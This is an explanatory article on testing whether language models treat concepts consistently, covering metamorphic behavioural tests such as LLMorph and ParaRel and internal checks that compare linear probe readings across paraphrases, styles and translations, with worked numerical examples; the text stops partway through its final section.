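# Using internal concept probes to test whether a model treats a concept consistently

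## Invariance properties, behavioural tests and probes

An invariance test changes an input to a machine-learning model in a way that should not matter, and checks whether the result stays the same. With a language model, the change may be a new wording, a translation, different surrounding text or a different position in a long document. Most such tests compare the model's answers. Researchers can also look inside the model, using small classifiers called probes, to check whether it handles the underlying concept the same way each time.

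*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) uses two sentences with a gap at the end, "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___", to introduce a test of factual consistency. Both gaps should be filled with the network that first showed the television series, which was Showtime. If a model fills in "Showtime" both times, its answers are consistent across the two wordings. It is harder to define what it would mean for the model to treat them the same internally. The numbers it computes while processing the two sentences will never be identical, because the sentences differ, but the part of those numbers that carries the fact about Homeland, and not the choice of verb, could be identical or nearly so.

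A model can give the same answer to two wordings of a question without representing the fact the same way internally, and the reverse is also possible. When the answers match, the model might hold one record of the fact and reach it from both wordings, or it might have learned two separate word associations during training, one per phrase, that happen to end in the same name. The model's internal activations might also carry the same fact for both wordings, while a later stage of the computation still turns them into two different answers.

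### Activations, concepts and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced. An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one input or one token. The list is often thousands of numbers long, and no engineer assigned a meaning to any of them.

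A concept, in the sense that matters here, is a property people can label in inputs, such as "true", "harmful" or, for a photograph, "contains a leg". Labels are what make a probe possible. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a concept from a model's activations while the model stays fixed. They gather examples with the concept and examples without it, run them all through the model, save the activations at a chosen layer, and fit the classifier to tell the two groups apart. Then they try it on examples that played no part in the fitting. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by a weight and adds up the results:

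$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

A score $s$ above zero counts as "concept present". The weights $w$ form the concept direction, along which activations with and without the concept differ. The constant $b$ sets the cut-off along that direction.

Researchers often report a probe's AUC (also written AUROC), the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a probe for truth gives three true statements the scores 2.1, 0.9 and 0.3, and three false statements the scores 0.5, −0.4 and −1.2. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible true-false pairs, all except 0.3 against 0.5, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

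Probes became popular in the second half of the 2010s. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that early studies tried to recover linguistic properties, such as syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length, from a layer's activations, and that by 2019 they had catalogued many that could be recovered. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) counts the correlational nature of probing as one of the method's shortcomings. A probe with a high AUC shows that the activations contain enough information to recover the label, but not that the model uses that information when it produces an answer.

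A result is invariant if it stays the same when the input changes in a way that should not matter. If $f(x)$ is the result on input $x$ and $T$ is the change, invariance means $f(T(x)) = f(x)$. A result is equivariant if it changes in a known way when the input does, as a statement's truth value flips when the statement is negated. Equivariance means $f(T(x)) = S(f(x))$, where $S$ is the expected change in the result, here the swap of "true" and "false".

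The result $f$ can be the model's answer or a probe reading. Comparing answers is a behavioural test, which uses only the model's outputs, while comparing probe readings is an internal check. Both usually use matched pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as wording, but are alike in the concept under test. Which changes should affect the result depends on that concept. For example, translating an English sentence into Dutch should not change a reading of "true", but it should change a reading of "written in English".

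### Metamorphic testing

The logic of behavioural tests for invariance comes from software engineering. In 1998 T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing for programs whose correct output nobody can cheaply look up or compute, a difficulty that testers call the oracle problem. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, illustrates the idea with squaring. A tester may not know the square of some long number, but does know that the number and its negative have the same square, so a program that returns two different values must contain a fault. The rule about squares is a metamorphic relation: a rule saying how the outputs for two related inputs must relate, which needs no correct answer to check. Formally it is an implication,

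$$R_i(x_1, x_2) \Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1), f(x_2)),$$

so that whenever the input relation $R_i$ holds (one number is the negative of the other), the output relation $R_o$ must hold too (the squares are equal).

*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in four steps, and *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports a test of OpenAI's GPT-4o that illustrates them. First, the tester takes a source input, here a one-line passage stating that a glacier forms in an area called a cirque, together with a question about which geological features glaciers form. Second, the tester makes the follow-up input by applying the chosen change to the source input, here inserting random extra spaces into the text. The third step is execution, in which the model receives both versions under the same instructions,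 including to reply "unknown" if the passage does not contain the answer. GPT-4o replied "unknown" to the original and "cirque" to the version with extra spaces. The fourth step is the relation check. Extra spaces should not alter the answer, so the tester records a violation because the two answers differ.

This test doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. If two inputs have the same correct answer and the model gives two different ones, at least one of them is wrong. Here the wrong one was "cirque", because the passage gives the place where glaciers form but nothing that glaciers form. A tester can therefore write a relation once and apply it to any number of unlabelled texts, whereas a conventional test would need a person to label each one.

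If the relation holds for the inputs tested, a violation guarantees an error somewhere, but two matching answers may both be wrong. The relation is certain for squares and less certain for prose. Zheng and colleagues suggest, as a reasonable relation for a sentiment classifier, that "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" should receive the same label. That seems right if the labels are positive, neutral and negative, but it would fail for a numerical score, since "excellent" is higher praise.

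### The LLMorph experiments

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, tried the method on a large scale. They went through 1,024 papers, found 44 that spelled out metamorphic relations for language tasks, and extracted 191 relations from them. The most common kind of relation requires equivalent outputs, and the second most common requires different ones. Their tool, LLMorph, implements 36 of the 191. For source inputs, they sampled a thousand examples from each of four datasets, which cover question answering from a passage (SQuAD2), inference from one sentence to another (SNLI), sentiment (SST2) and the relation between two entities in a text (Re-DocRED).

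The tests covered three models: the November 2023 version of GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and Hermes 2, an open model. All three date from 2023 and 2024 and are now outdated, so their failure rates describe that generation of models, but the lessons about the method remain more relevant.

Across 561,267 test runs, an average of 18% violated the relation being tested. GPT-4 had the lowest rate at 14%, followed by Llama 3 at 18% and Hermes 2 at 21%. Rates varied more between tasks than between models, at 12% for question answering, 17% for inference, 25% for sentiment and 32% for relations between entities. Plain paraphrase produced violations in 17% of runs. Rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. The lowest rate came from a test of logic, which requires that if one sentence implies a second and the second implies a third, the model does not call the first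 and the third contradictory. The highest came from a test of equivariance, in which the tester swaps two entities that stand in an asymmetrical relation and expects the model to name the opposite relation.

The three researchers examined 967 of these violations by hand (the paper's introduction gives the number as 937) and judged 62% to be real errors, which leaves about 38% as false alarms. Counting only the real errors would lower the 18% failure rate to about 11%. This correction is rough because the sample drew equally on every combination of model, task and relation, rather than in proportion to how often each one failed.

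False alarms most often occurred because a relation changed the input too much or too little. One relation, meant to introduce a harmless misspelling, turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile, which is too garbled for a wrong answer to count against the model. Other false alarms arose when the tool compared the outputs. To decide whether two free-text answers meant the same, LLMorph computed a similarity score and counted 0.8 or more as "same" and 0.4 or less as "different". This method sometimes failed to match two phrasings of "I don't know". It also flagged answers that differed but were both right, such as that Charles II was the son of Charles I and that he was his successor. Inference between sentences, which has only three possible output labels, had no false alarms from comparing outputs. The false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the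 task.

A language model may also answer the same question differently on two occasions, so some test failures may be due to chance. Cho and colleagues took 99,099 test groups that had failed once and reran each nine more times. Of these groups, 28% failed all ten times and 62% failed at least six times. The team concludes that randomness is not a major concern, which seems a little generous, since nearly four in ten groups failed in half of their runs or fewer. The figures are at least a reason to measure how often a model's answer changes when the same question is repeated before interpreting its response to a reworded one.

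The datasets came with human labels, which LLMorph doesn't need, and so the researchers could also check what the method misses. They sorted the runs by whether the relation held and whether the model's answer to the source input was correct:

| | Source answer correct | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | about 53% | about 27% |
| Relation violated | about 11% | about 10% |

The 11% in the lower left are faults that checking the original questions against an answer key would have missed. In the other direction, the method missed the 27% of runs where the source answer was wrong but the relation still held. These make up nearly three quarters of all runs that started from a wrong answer. Entity relations raise the 27%, probably because two entities can be related in several ways and the comparison may mark a valid alternative as wrong. But the pattern is even stronger in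 question answering, where the source answer was wrong in 24% of all runs and the relation held anyway in most of these (21% of all runs). A model that gets a question wrong tends to get the altered version wrong as well, and a consistency test does not detect the error.

A violation also does little to identify its cause. Terragni points out that in ordinary software, a failing test leads the programmer to a place in the code. With a language model, the cause may lie in billions of parameters. The output alone can't show whether the model misinterpreted the altered question, or interpreted it correctly and made an error later.

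### Paraphrase tests from ParaRel onwards

ParaRel, the 2021 test by Elazar and colleagues, varies only the wording. It consists of 328 sentence patterns, such as "X was born in Y", for 38 relations, with two to twenty wordings per relation. Experts wrote and corrected the patterns by hand. Graduate students who judged a sample agreed with the experts 95.5% of the time that the patterns were paraphrases. Elazar and colleagues tested versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, models from 2018 and 2019 that fill in a masked word in a sentence rather than hold a conversation.

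For a relation with $n$ wordings, the researchers compared the model's answers across all $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of wordings for every subject in the data. The consistency score was the share of pairs with the same answer. They left out the seven relations that allow several right answers, such as which countries border each other. They also made the task easier by restricting each model to a list of plausible answers for the relation.

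The best model, BERT-large, gave the same answer to both wordings in only 61.1% of pairs. Its consistency was 92% for capitals and 44% for ownership. Even when the two wordings used the same vocabulary and the same syntactic link between subject and object, so that little more than word order or tense could differ, its consistency was only 78.7%. For the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw, for example, BERT-large completed "was born in" with Amsterdam, "is native to" with Madagascar, and "is a ...-born person" with Luxembourg.

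ParaRel also shows that a high consistency score means little by itself. One baseline ignores the subject and always gives the most common answer for the relation. It is perfectly consistent and right 23.1% of the time. The researchers also trained the smaller BERT model with an added penalty for answering differently across wordings. On relations not used in this training, consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0% and accuracy rose slightly. But when they kept the penalty and dropped the usual language-modelling objective, consistency rose to 80.8% while accuracy fell to 16.9%.

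Newer models are more consistent across paraphrases, but some inconsistency remains, and average scores tend to hide it. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models validated paraphrases of factual and mathematical questions, with random sampling switched off. Accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points, but individual answers changed in both directions and the changes cancelled out. GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% on the original wordings of SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and 38.4% when the researchers gave each question the majority grade across its paraphrases. Yet the majority grade differed from the original grade on 13.9% of the questions, and on 29.7% the paraphrases did not all receive the same grade. This last figure was 7.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems. In the Qwen 3 family, larger versions and versions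 that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent.

*FormInv* (2026) tested more recent models on reworded mathematical items and found semantic consistency rates of 74% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 80% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 82% for GPT-4o. Repeating an identical prompt produced almost no variation, so the inconsistency comes from the wording rather than chance.

*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports a more favourable result, with high consistency for both models across five reformulations of each of 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu. Fifteen questions on a single subject is a narrow base, however. The study also measured similarity of meaning between whole answers, which is less strict than counting right and wrong answers, because two paragraphs of advice can be very similar and still differ on a fact the reader needs.

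### What agreement between answers leaves open

A model can score well on a consistency test even if it handles each wording separately. Suppose a model has learned the same facts once for each of two wordings, with no connection between the two sets. If it answers 90% of questions correctly in each wording, and its errors are independent, both answers will be correct 81% of the time, so the test will show at least 81% agreement. If it answered every question correctly, agreement would be 100%, but this would still not show whether the two sets were connected.

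Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, designed their study of "multisense consistency" with this difficulty in mind. The name comes from the philosopher Gottlob Frege, who distinguished an expression's reference from its sense, the way it presents what it refers to. For example, "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but present it differently. Someone who knows that both names refer to Venus should give the same answers to questions about it whichever name is used. Ohmer and colleagues tested the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, another model no longer in use, on simple facts and four standard benchmarks in English, German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish.

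They had the model write the paraphrases and translations itself. If GPT-3.5 translates an English sentence into German and then answers the two differently, its answers conflict with its own notion of equivalence rather than someone else's. They also asked each English question twice in the same words to measure how much disagreement was due to chance. Finally, they calculated the highest agreement possible given the model's accuracy in each wording. If a model is right on 80% of questions in one wording and 60% in another, its answers can match on at most 80% of them, because on at least 20% it must be right in one wording and wrong in the other.

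On nearly every topic, GPT-3.5 answered less consistently when a question was paraphrased than when it was repeated, but the size of the gap varied widely. When asked who won Olympic downhill medals, it gave matching answers 88.9% of the time if the question was repeated and 61.5% of the time if it was paraphrased. For writers' birth years, the rate fell only from 87.1% to 82.7%.

At least part of one of the larger drops probably comes from a change in the task. On a benchmark where the model must decide whether one sentence entails another, consistency fell from 96.0% with repetition to 56.3% with paraphrase. But GPT-3.5's paraphrase of the instructions had replaced "entails" with "supports", which is a weaker relation, and its accuracy rose by almost ten points under the new instructions. When the researchers paraphrased only the sentences and kept the instructions fixed, consistency was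 86.7%. Letting the model write its own matched pairs leaves room for such changes in meaning.

Ohmer and colleagues examine right and wrong answers separately. They argue that consistent wrong answers are stronger evidence of a shared meaning than consistent correct ones. Suppose the correct answer to a question is Rabat, but a model answers "Marrakesh" in English and "Marrakesch" in German. The same mistake is unlikely to come from two independent sources, so a common origin inside the model is the better explanation. A true fact, however, is likely to appear in both the English and the German training text, so a model could learn it separately in each language. GPT-3.5 was more consistent on questions it had answered correctly in English than on those it had got wrong. The difference was larger than under plain repetition of the same question, so chance could not account for all of it.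 Ohmer and colleagues conclude that the model had inferred a significant share of its answers separately for each form of the question.

This is a good argument, but it is stronger when there are more ways to be wrong. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always agree, so their agreement provides no evidence. This problem affects two of the four benchmarks, which offer only two options. Open questions are better, though some wrong answers are still more likely than others. When GPT-3.5 named different skiers for the same medal, they were mostly winners of other medals in that race or of other competitions. A model can also agree with itself across wordings because it gives a default answer, not because it interprets the wordings the same way. BERT-large attributed Yahoo! Messenger to Microsoft under three wordings in ParaRel. That may reflect a single false belief about the product,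 or just a habit of putting "Microsoft" after any mention of software, much like the baseline rule that always gives the most common answer.

Another of the study's analyses avoids these problems by linking the language of the question to the subject matter. GPT-3.5 did relatively better on facts about writers and companies when the question was in the language of the country concerned, except for Italian questions about writers. On Dutch writers, for example, its accuracy in Dutch was almost four points above its average across the languages. This pattern should not appear if the model stores each fact once and can reach it from every language.

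Ohmer and colleagues acknowledge that their method mainly provides "negative evidence". Inconsistent answers show that the model depends on form, but a model could answer consistently either because it relies on a common meaning or because it has mastered each form separately. More questions of the same kind won't distinguish these possibilities, since both predict the same outputs.

Comparing whole activations reveals little about how consistently a model treats a fact. Using ParaRel, Elazar and colleagues took the last-layer activation at the masked word for each combination of subject and wording, and grouped these activations by similarity. The groups mostly followed the wording rather than the subject, even for a relation between countries and capitals on which BERT-large's answers were highly consistent. For all but one of the models, how strongly the activations clustered had almost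 no correlation with how consistent the answers were. They suggest that the distance between two activations largely reflects features of a sentence that have no bearing on the answer. If so, the fact has to be read from a smaller part of the activation. A linear probe does this by scoring each activation along a single concept direction and ignoring differences at right angles to it.

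## How an internal invariance check is built

An internal check is built like a metamorphic test, but the tester compares probe readings instead of answers, which takes more decisions. The tester has to state the property, make matched pairs, choose a layer and a token to read from, train the probe, compare its readings, and decide how large a difference to tolerate.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, took all of these steps with four open language models of two to eight billion parameters. They trained a probe to separate correct medical answers from wrong ones in textbook prose, then tested whether it still worked when the answers were worded as a patient or a hurried doctor would word them.

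### Stating the property and making matched pairs

A usable statement of the property specifies the concept, the change to the text, and how that change should affect the probe's reading. In Mishra and colleagues' test, the concept was medical correctness and the change was in writing style, which should not have affected the reading. If they had negated the answers instead, the reading should have flipped.

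The statement should also specify how large the change may be. Bunne, Rahmann and Wolf (2018), in *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, rotated, zoomed and blurred photographs by increasing amounts until two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet, changed their answers. Both classifiers were stable up to a threshold that depended on the transformation and the object. Rotation sharply lowered their confidence for most objects but did not change it for an orange.

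An invariance check has to test more than invariance, because a model that computed identical activations for every input would pass perfectly. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) therefore requires both that a text and its paraphrase have nearly equal activations and that texts with different meanings remain distinguishable. Real networks can come close to responding identically to every input. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) reports that rotating an image changed the outputs of untrained networks less than those of trained ones. The researchers suspect that an untrained network barely reacts to its input at all. The test data must therefore include inputs that differ in the concept as well as pairs that share it.

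Mishra and colleagues took 500 questions from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing exam, and combined each with its correct answer and, separately, with one wrong answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote every combination in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a doctor's abbreviated notes, and internet slang with fillers such as "tbh" and "lol", giving 500 × 2 × 4 = 4,000 texts. Two texts that give the same answer to the same question in different styles form a matched pair, and the correct and wrong answers to a question provide the contrast.

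Only the style changes within a pair, which matters because moving a probe to a new dataset changes the wording, topics, kinds of wrong answer and difficulty all at once. Earlier researchers had often moved truth probes between datasets in this way and disagreed about whether they still worked. Mishra and colleagues varied these factors separately. A change of style lowered the AUC by about 0.10 on average, while a move to medical specialties absent from the training data lowered it by only 0.03. Moving to two other exam collections lowered it by 0.12 and 0.21. To test whether question format explained the largest loss, they rewrote 100 questions from that collection as MedQA-style case descriptions and kept the answers word for word. Format did not explain the loss, which leaves the content of the collection or the way its wrong answers were written.

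A rewriting model can also change the meaning by accident, as GPT-3.5 did when it replaced "entails" with "supports". To guard against this, Mishra and colleagues had a second model (Gemini 3 Flash) produce its own rewrites, repeated the analysis without the wrong answers that had been rewritten badly, and tested the probe on 84 questions that members of the public had posted online. The result for style held each time.

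### Choosing the layer and the token

A model with 32 layers computes 6,400 activations for a text of 200 tokens, one per token at each layer. The tester usually needs only one per input, taken from a position that plays the same role in both members of a pair. Mishra and colleagues put every text into a prompt that asked "Is this answer medically correct?" and took the activation at the last token of the question. Since the question was the same in all four styles, differences between these activations had to come from the text. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, used the last token of the statement itself. This is simpler, but a typo or a translation can then change the token at which the activation is taken.

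Another option is to average the activations over many tokens. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports that for one model, Gemma 3, averaging over the text of a task gave visibly worse probes than reading a single token at the boundary between the user's message and the model's reply. But in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) probed finished replies for truthfulness and found that averaging over the reply worked best. There seems to be no general rule, so researchers compare several positions on held-out data.

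They choose the layer in the same way. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found that intermediate layers gave better probes than the last layer in every language model it considered, and that a layer about 60% of the way through was a good fixed choice.

The choice of layer can distort an invariance check. For each writing style, Mishra and colleagues reported the layer with the highest AUC on that style's own test examples. This slightly inflates every score and means that the styles being compared may be scored at different layers. The effect is probably small here, because typically about eight layers did roughly as well as the best one. For the other exam collections, they used a stricter procedure and kept the layer that had worked best on MedQA.

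A comparison of concept directions must use the same layer throughout, because probes from different layers can point in different directions even when the input is the same. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) measured how far the directions for 17 types of concept turned across the layers where each concept forms, in 29 model architectures. The average cosine between the directions at the start and end of those layers was 0.285, an angle of more than 70 degrees.

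### Training the probe

With the layer and token fixed, each input $x$ has one activation $h(x)$ and one probe score, $s(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b$. The usual way to find $w$ and $b$ is logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise the average of $-\log p$ over the positive examples and $-\log(1-p)$ over the negative ones. Confident mistakes raise this average the most. A simpler method sets $w$ to the average positive activation minus the average negative activation and puts the threshold halfway between the two groups. In the medical study, the two methods did equally well, and replacing the linear probe with a small neural network brought no meaningful improvement.

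A probe can classify all its training examples correctly without having learned the concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes for 148 visual concepts, such as "dog" and "building", with 50 positive and 50 negative images each. Every probe classified all its training images correctly, which is almost always possible when an activation contains far more numbers, and the probe therefore has far more weights, than there are images. Accuracy on new images averaged 81%, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because a second set of probes reached 74% after training on images that the first set had mistaken for the concept, with no images of the concept itself. A probe can evidently score well by detecting things that tend to accompany a concept.

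The held-out examples also have to involve facts that were not in the training set. If the textbook version of a fact were in the training set and its slang version in the test set, the probe might succeed by recognising the fact. Mishra and colleagues therefore kept all versions of each fact in the same set, with 400 facts for training and 100 for testing. As a control, they trained another probe on the same activations with the labels shuffled. If this probe does better than guessing, something other than the concept is leaking into the test.

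### Comparing whole activations

The most direct comparison leaves the probe out. If $T(x)$ is the changed version of $x$, the raw activation distance is

$$d(x) = \lVert h(T(x)) - h(x) \rVert,$$

the length of the straight line between the two activations. Some researchers use the cosine of the angle between the activations instead. *LinguaMap* (2026), for instance, averages the activations over all tokens of a prompt and of its translation, and follows the cosine from layer to layer to find where the two languages part.

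A tester can judge whether the distance between two inputs' activations is large only by comparing it with the distances between other inputs. *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025) compared the distances between questions and their paraphrases with the distances between questions and hard negatives, which here are questions with similar words but a different meaning. The hard negatives shared more vocabulary with the original questions than the paraphrases did (a mean similarity of 0.61, against 0.51), yet the paraphrases lay closer in activation space. This differs from the result for BERT-large, whose activations grouped mainly by wording, and shows that raw distance can sometimes track meaning.

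Vision researchers have worked longest on this problem of scale. Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, take one unit at a time, meaning one of the numbers in an activation. They record its value in a table with a row for each image and a column for each transformation, such as a rotation by a certain angle. The variance within a row comes from the transformations, since the image stays the same. The variance within a column comes from differences between images. Their normalised variance is the ratio

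$$\text{NV} = \frac{\text{average variance within rows}}{\text{average variance within columns}}.$$

Suppose a unit's value is 4 for an upright car and 6 for a rotated one, and 10 for an upright ship and 12 for a rotated one. The variance is 2 between the two orientations of each object and 18 between the two objects at each orientation. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of about 0.11. A ratio of 0 means exact invariance, a ratio below 1 means the transformation affects the unit less than the choice of image does, and a ratio above 1 means it affects the unit more. The division is necessary because the size of the values differs greatly between layers and datasets.

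A distance-based version replaces each variance with the average distance between all pairs of values in the row or column. The two versions are equivalent when the distances are squared. Other distances are useful for a unit that responds only to some classes of object, because its values do not cluster around one average. They also let researchers compare whole blocks of units at once.

An older measure, proposed by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues in 2009, divides how often a unit exceeds a threshold on transformed versions of an input by how often it does so on inputs in general. Quiroga and colleagues tested both approaches on image networks they had trained with progressively stronger transformations, which should have made the networks progressively more invariant. Normalised variance followed the expected order, but the 2009 measure often gave lower invariance scores to the networks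 with the extra training.

Kvinge and colleagues normalise similarly, but for the whole activation. They measure how far each transformed version of an image lies from the average of all its versions, and divide by the typical distance between different images. They compared ordinary networks with networks that have rotation built into their design. The specially designed networks were more invariant by straight-line distance but less invariant by cosine. One possible reason for the cosine result is that the ordinary networks spread different images further apart, which enlarges the denominator. Reports of such results need to include the distance used, since a different one may reverse the finding.

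These measures have two limits when used to test a concept. First, differences between activations may disappear later in the computation. Kvinge and colleagues prove that a network's output is invariant if its internal features are exactly invariant, but that the output can also be invariant when the features are not. Second, normalised variance measures units one at a time, whereas a concept direction usually combines many. The tester can reduce both problems by putting the probe score $s(x)$ in the table instead of a single unit, so that only movement along the concept direction counts.

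### Comparing probe readings

The remaining measures use the probe. A is the original condition, B is the changed condition, and $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the directions of the probes trained in A and B, respectively.

The flip rate is the share of matched pairs whose two members get probe scores on opposite sides of zero, and so get different probe labels. Once the probe exists, measuring the flip rate needs no further labels, so a tester can apply it to any number of unlabelled pairs, much like a metamorphic relation. The measure is crude because it ignores how much the score changes. A drop from 5 to 0.2 does not count as a flip, but a drop from 0.1 to −0.1 does. Some researchers therefore also record the margin, which is the distance of the score from the threshold.

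A transfer test trains a probe in A and tests it in B. The loss of AUC is

$$\Delta_{\text{transfer}} = \text{AUC}(w_A \text{ on } A) - \text{AUC}(w_A \text{ on } B).$$

The losses in the medical study are of this kind. A refit test trains a new probe within B and tests it there, on held-out examples:

$$\Delta_{\text{refit}} = \text{AUC}(w_A \text{ on } A) - \text{AUC}(w_B \text{ on } B).$$

Haller and colleagues distinguish sharply between the two. In their view, a transfer test measures a probe's practical usefulness, not how generally the model can use its knowledge, so they trained and tested their probes on the altered statements. This is right about failures, since a probe that fails in B may be using the wrong direction, but it seems too strong for successes. If a probe trained only on textbook prose ranks statements in slang just as well, one direction carries the label in both styles.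 A refit test could not have shown this, because a new probe may succeed in B by using a quite different feature of the activations.

The fifth measure compares the two directions:

$$\cos(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A \cdot w_B}{\lVert w_A \rVert \, \lVert w_B \rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity between two probes' directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Schwalbe (2021) used it in an early internal check, described in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*. She trained separate probes for body parts of people who appeared small, medium-sized or large in photographs, and compared each with a probe trained on all sizes.

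The plain cosine can badly misjudge how well a probe will transfer. Take the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3), and suppose the second number in the activation is the same for every input. The two probes then rank all inputs identically, because only the first number varies, but their cosine is −0.8. Language-model activations raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, since most of their variation lies along relatively few directions. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, recommend a weighted version:

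$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations in B, which records how much they vary in each direction. In the two-number example the weighted cosine is 1, as it should be. Across 24 datasets and three language models, it predicted transfer AUC almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of at least 0.93 in every condition. The plain cosine explained as little as 6%.

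The transfer AUC and the weighted cosine both depend on one ratio when the scores in each class follow a bell curve and the classes are of equal size. Let $r$ be the gap between the average scores of the two classes, divided by the spread of scores within a class. The AUC is then $\Phi(r/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. The weighted cosine is close to $r/\sqrt{4+r^2}$, provided that a probe trained in B separates the classes well. At $r = 1$ the AUC is 0.76 and the cosine is 0.45, and at $r = 2$ they are 0.92 and 0.71. Both curves flatten at a similar rate, so one plotted against the other is nearly a straight line. The line fits less well when one class is rare or when $w_B$ is a simple difference of averages. The weighted cosine also requires labelled examples from B, and a tester who has those can compute the transfer AUC directly, so the cosine is more useful for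 explaining a failed transfer than for predicting one with less work.

A moderate angle between probe directions may do little harm. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) moved probes between related models rather than between wordings, and found that the old probes still transferred even though the directions had rotated. If the activations in each class spread equally in all directions, an old probe would keep a fraction of the new probe's class separation equal to the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.87 at 30 degrees and 0.71 at 45.

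### Setting a tolerance

No real model shows a difference of exactly zero. Quiroga and colleagues also tried testing only whether a difference exists. They ran a standard significance test on each unit, with perfect invariance as the null hypothesis, and rejected it for almost every unit of a network trained to be invariant. With enough data, such a test will detect differences far too small to matter. The tester therefore needs to set a limit above zero and justify it.

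The limit must account for sampling error. Mishra and colleagues randomly resampled their test facts 1,000 times and recomputed the AUC each time, which gave a range of plausible values for every score. They kept the correct and wrong versions of each fact together when resampling, because treating them as independent would have made the ranges too narrow. Two ranges that do not overlap suggest a real difference. However, Mishra and colleagues note that overlapping ranges do not show that two conditions are equal, because a small test produces wide ranges that overlap easily.

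To claim invariance, a tester can fix the largest acceptable loss in advance and then check that the whole plausible range for the loss lies below it. With 100 positive and 100 negative examples, an AUC of 0.8 is uncertain by about 0.06 in either direction, so it would be hard to rule out a loss of 0.05 with a test of that size. Using the same facts in both conditions narrows the range.

The limit also depends on how the probe will be used. Mishra and colleagues describe truth readings as largely robust to style, with a loss of about 0.10, which is modest compared with the 0.21 for another exam collection. But a drop from 0.85 to 0.75, for example, would remove more than a quarter of a probe's advantage over guessing, which might be too much for a tool that flags dangerous medical advice.

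Behavioural tests use repeated runs to measure chance variation. A probe reading taken from the prompt involves no random sampling, so these repeats are mostly unnecessary. The probe's own errors still cause flips, though, so the flip rate needs to be compared with the probe's error rate. If the probe mislabels 10% of the inputs in each condition, up to 20% of the pairs could flip for that reason alone.

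### A worked example in two dimensions

In a simple example, each activation has only two numbers. In condition A, all examples with the concept lie at (2, 0) and all examples without it lie at (−2, 0). The probe uses only the first number and has its threshold at zero, so $w_A = (1, 0)$ and $b = 0$. The scores are 2 and −2, which gives an AUC of 1 in A. Condition B changes the activations in one of three ways.

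In Case 1, the positives move to (2, 5) and the negatives to (−2, 5). Each activation moves 5 units, more than the 4 units between the two classes in A. But the movement is at right angles to the concept direction, so the scores are still 2 and −2 and no label changes.

In Case 2, the positives move to (0, 2) and the negatives to (0, −2). The old probe gives every input a score of 0, so its AUC is 0.5. Since only scores above zero count as "present", it labels everything "absent", and half the pairs flip. A new probe trained in B uses the second number and separates the classes perfectly.

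In Case 3, the positives move to (5, 0) and the negatives to (1, 0). The old probe scores them 5 and 1. Positives still outrank negatives, so the AUC remains 1, but every score is now above zero, so the probe labels every negative "present". Half the pairs flip here too. A new probe would have the same direction but a threshold of 3.

| | Case 1: sideways shift | Case 2: new direction | Case 3: shifted scores |
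|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activation distance | 5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Flip rate | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| AUC in transfer test (loss) | 1 (0) | 0.5 (0.5) | 1 (0) |
| AUC in refit test (loss) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) |
| Cosine between directions | 1 | 0 | 1 |

### What the patterns mean

A large raw distance with no flips and no loss of AUC, as in Case 1, means that the change affected parts of the activation this probe ignores. The reading is invariant for the concept under test, but the change may still matter for another concept or for the model's answer.

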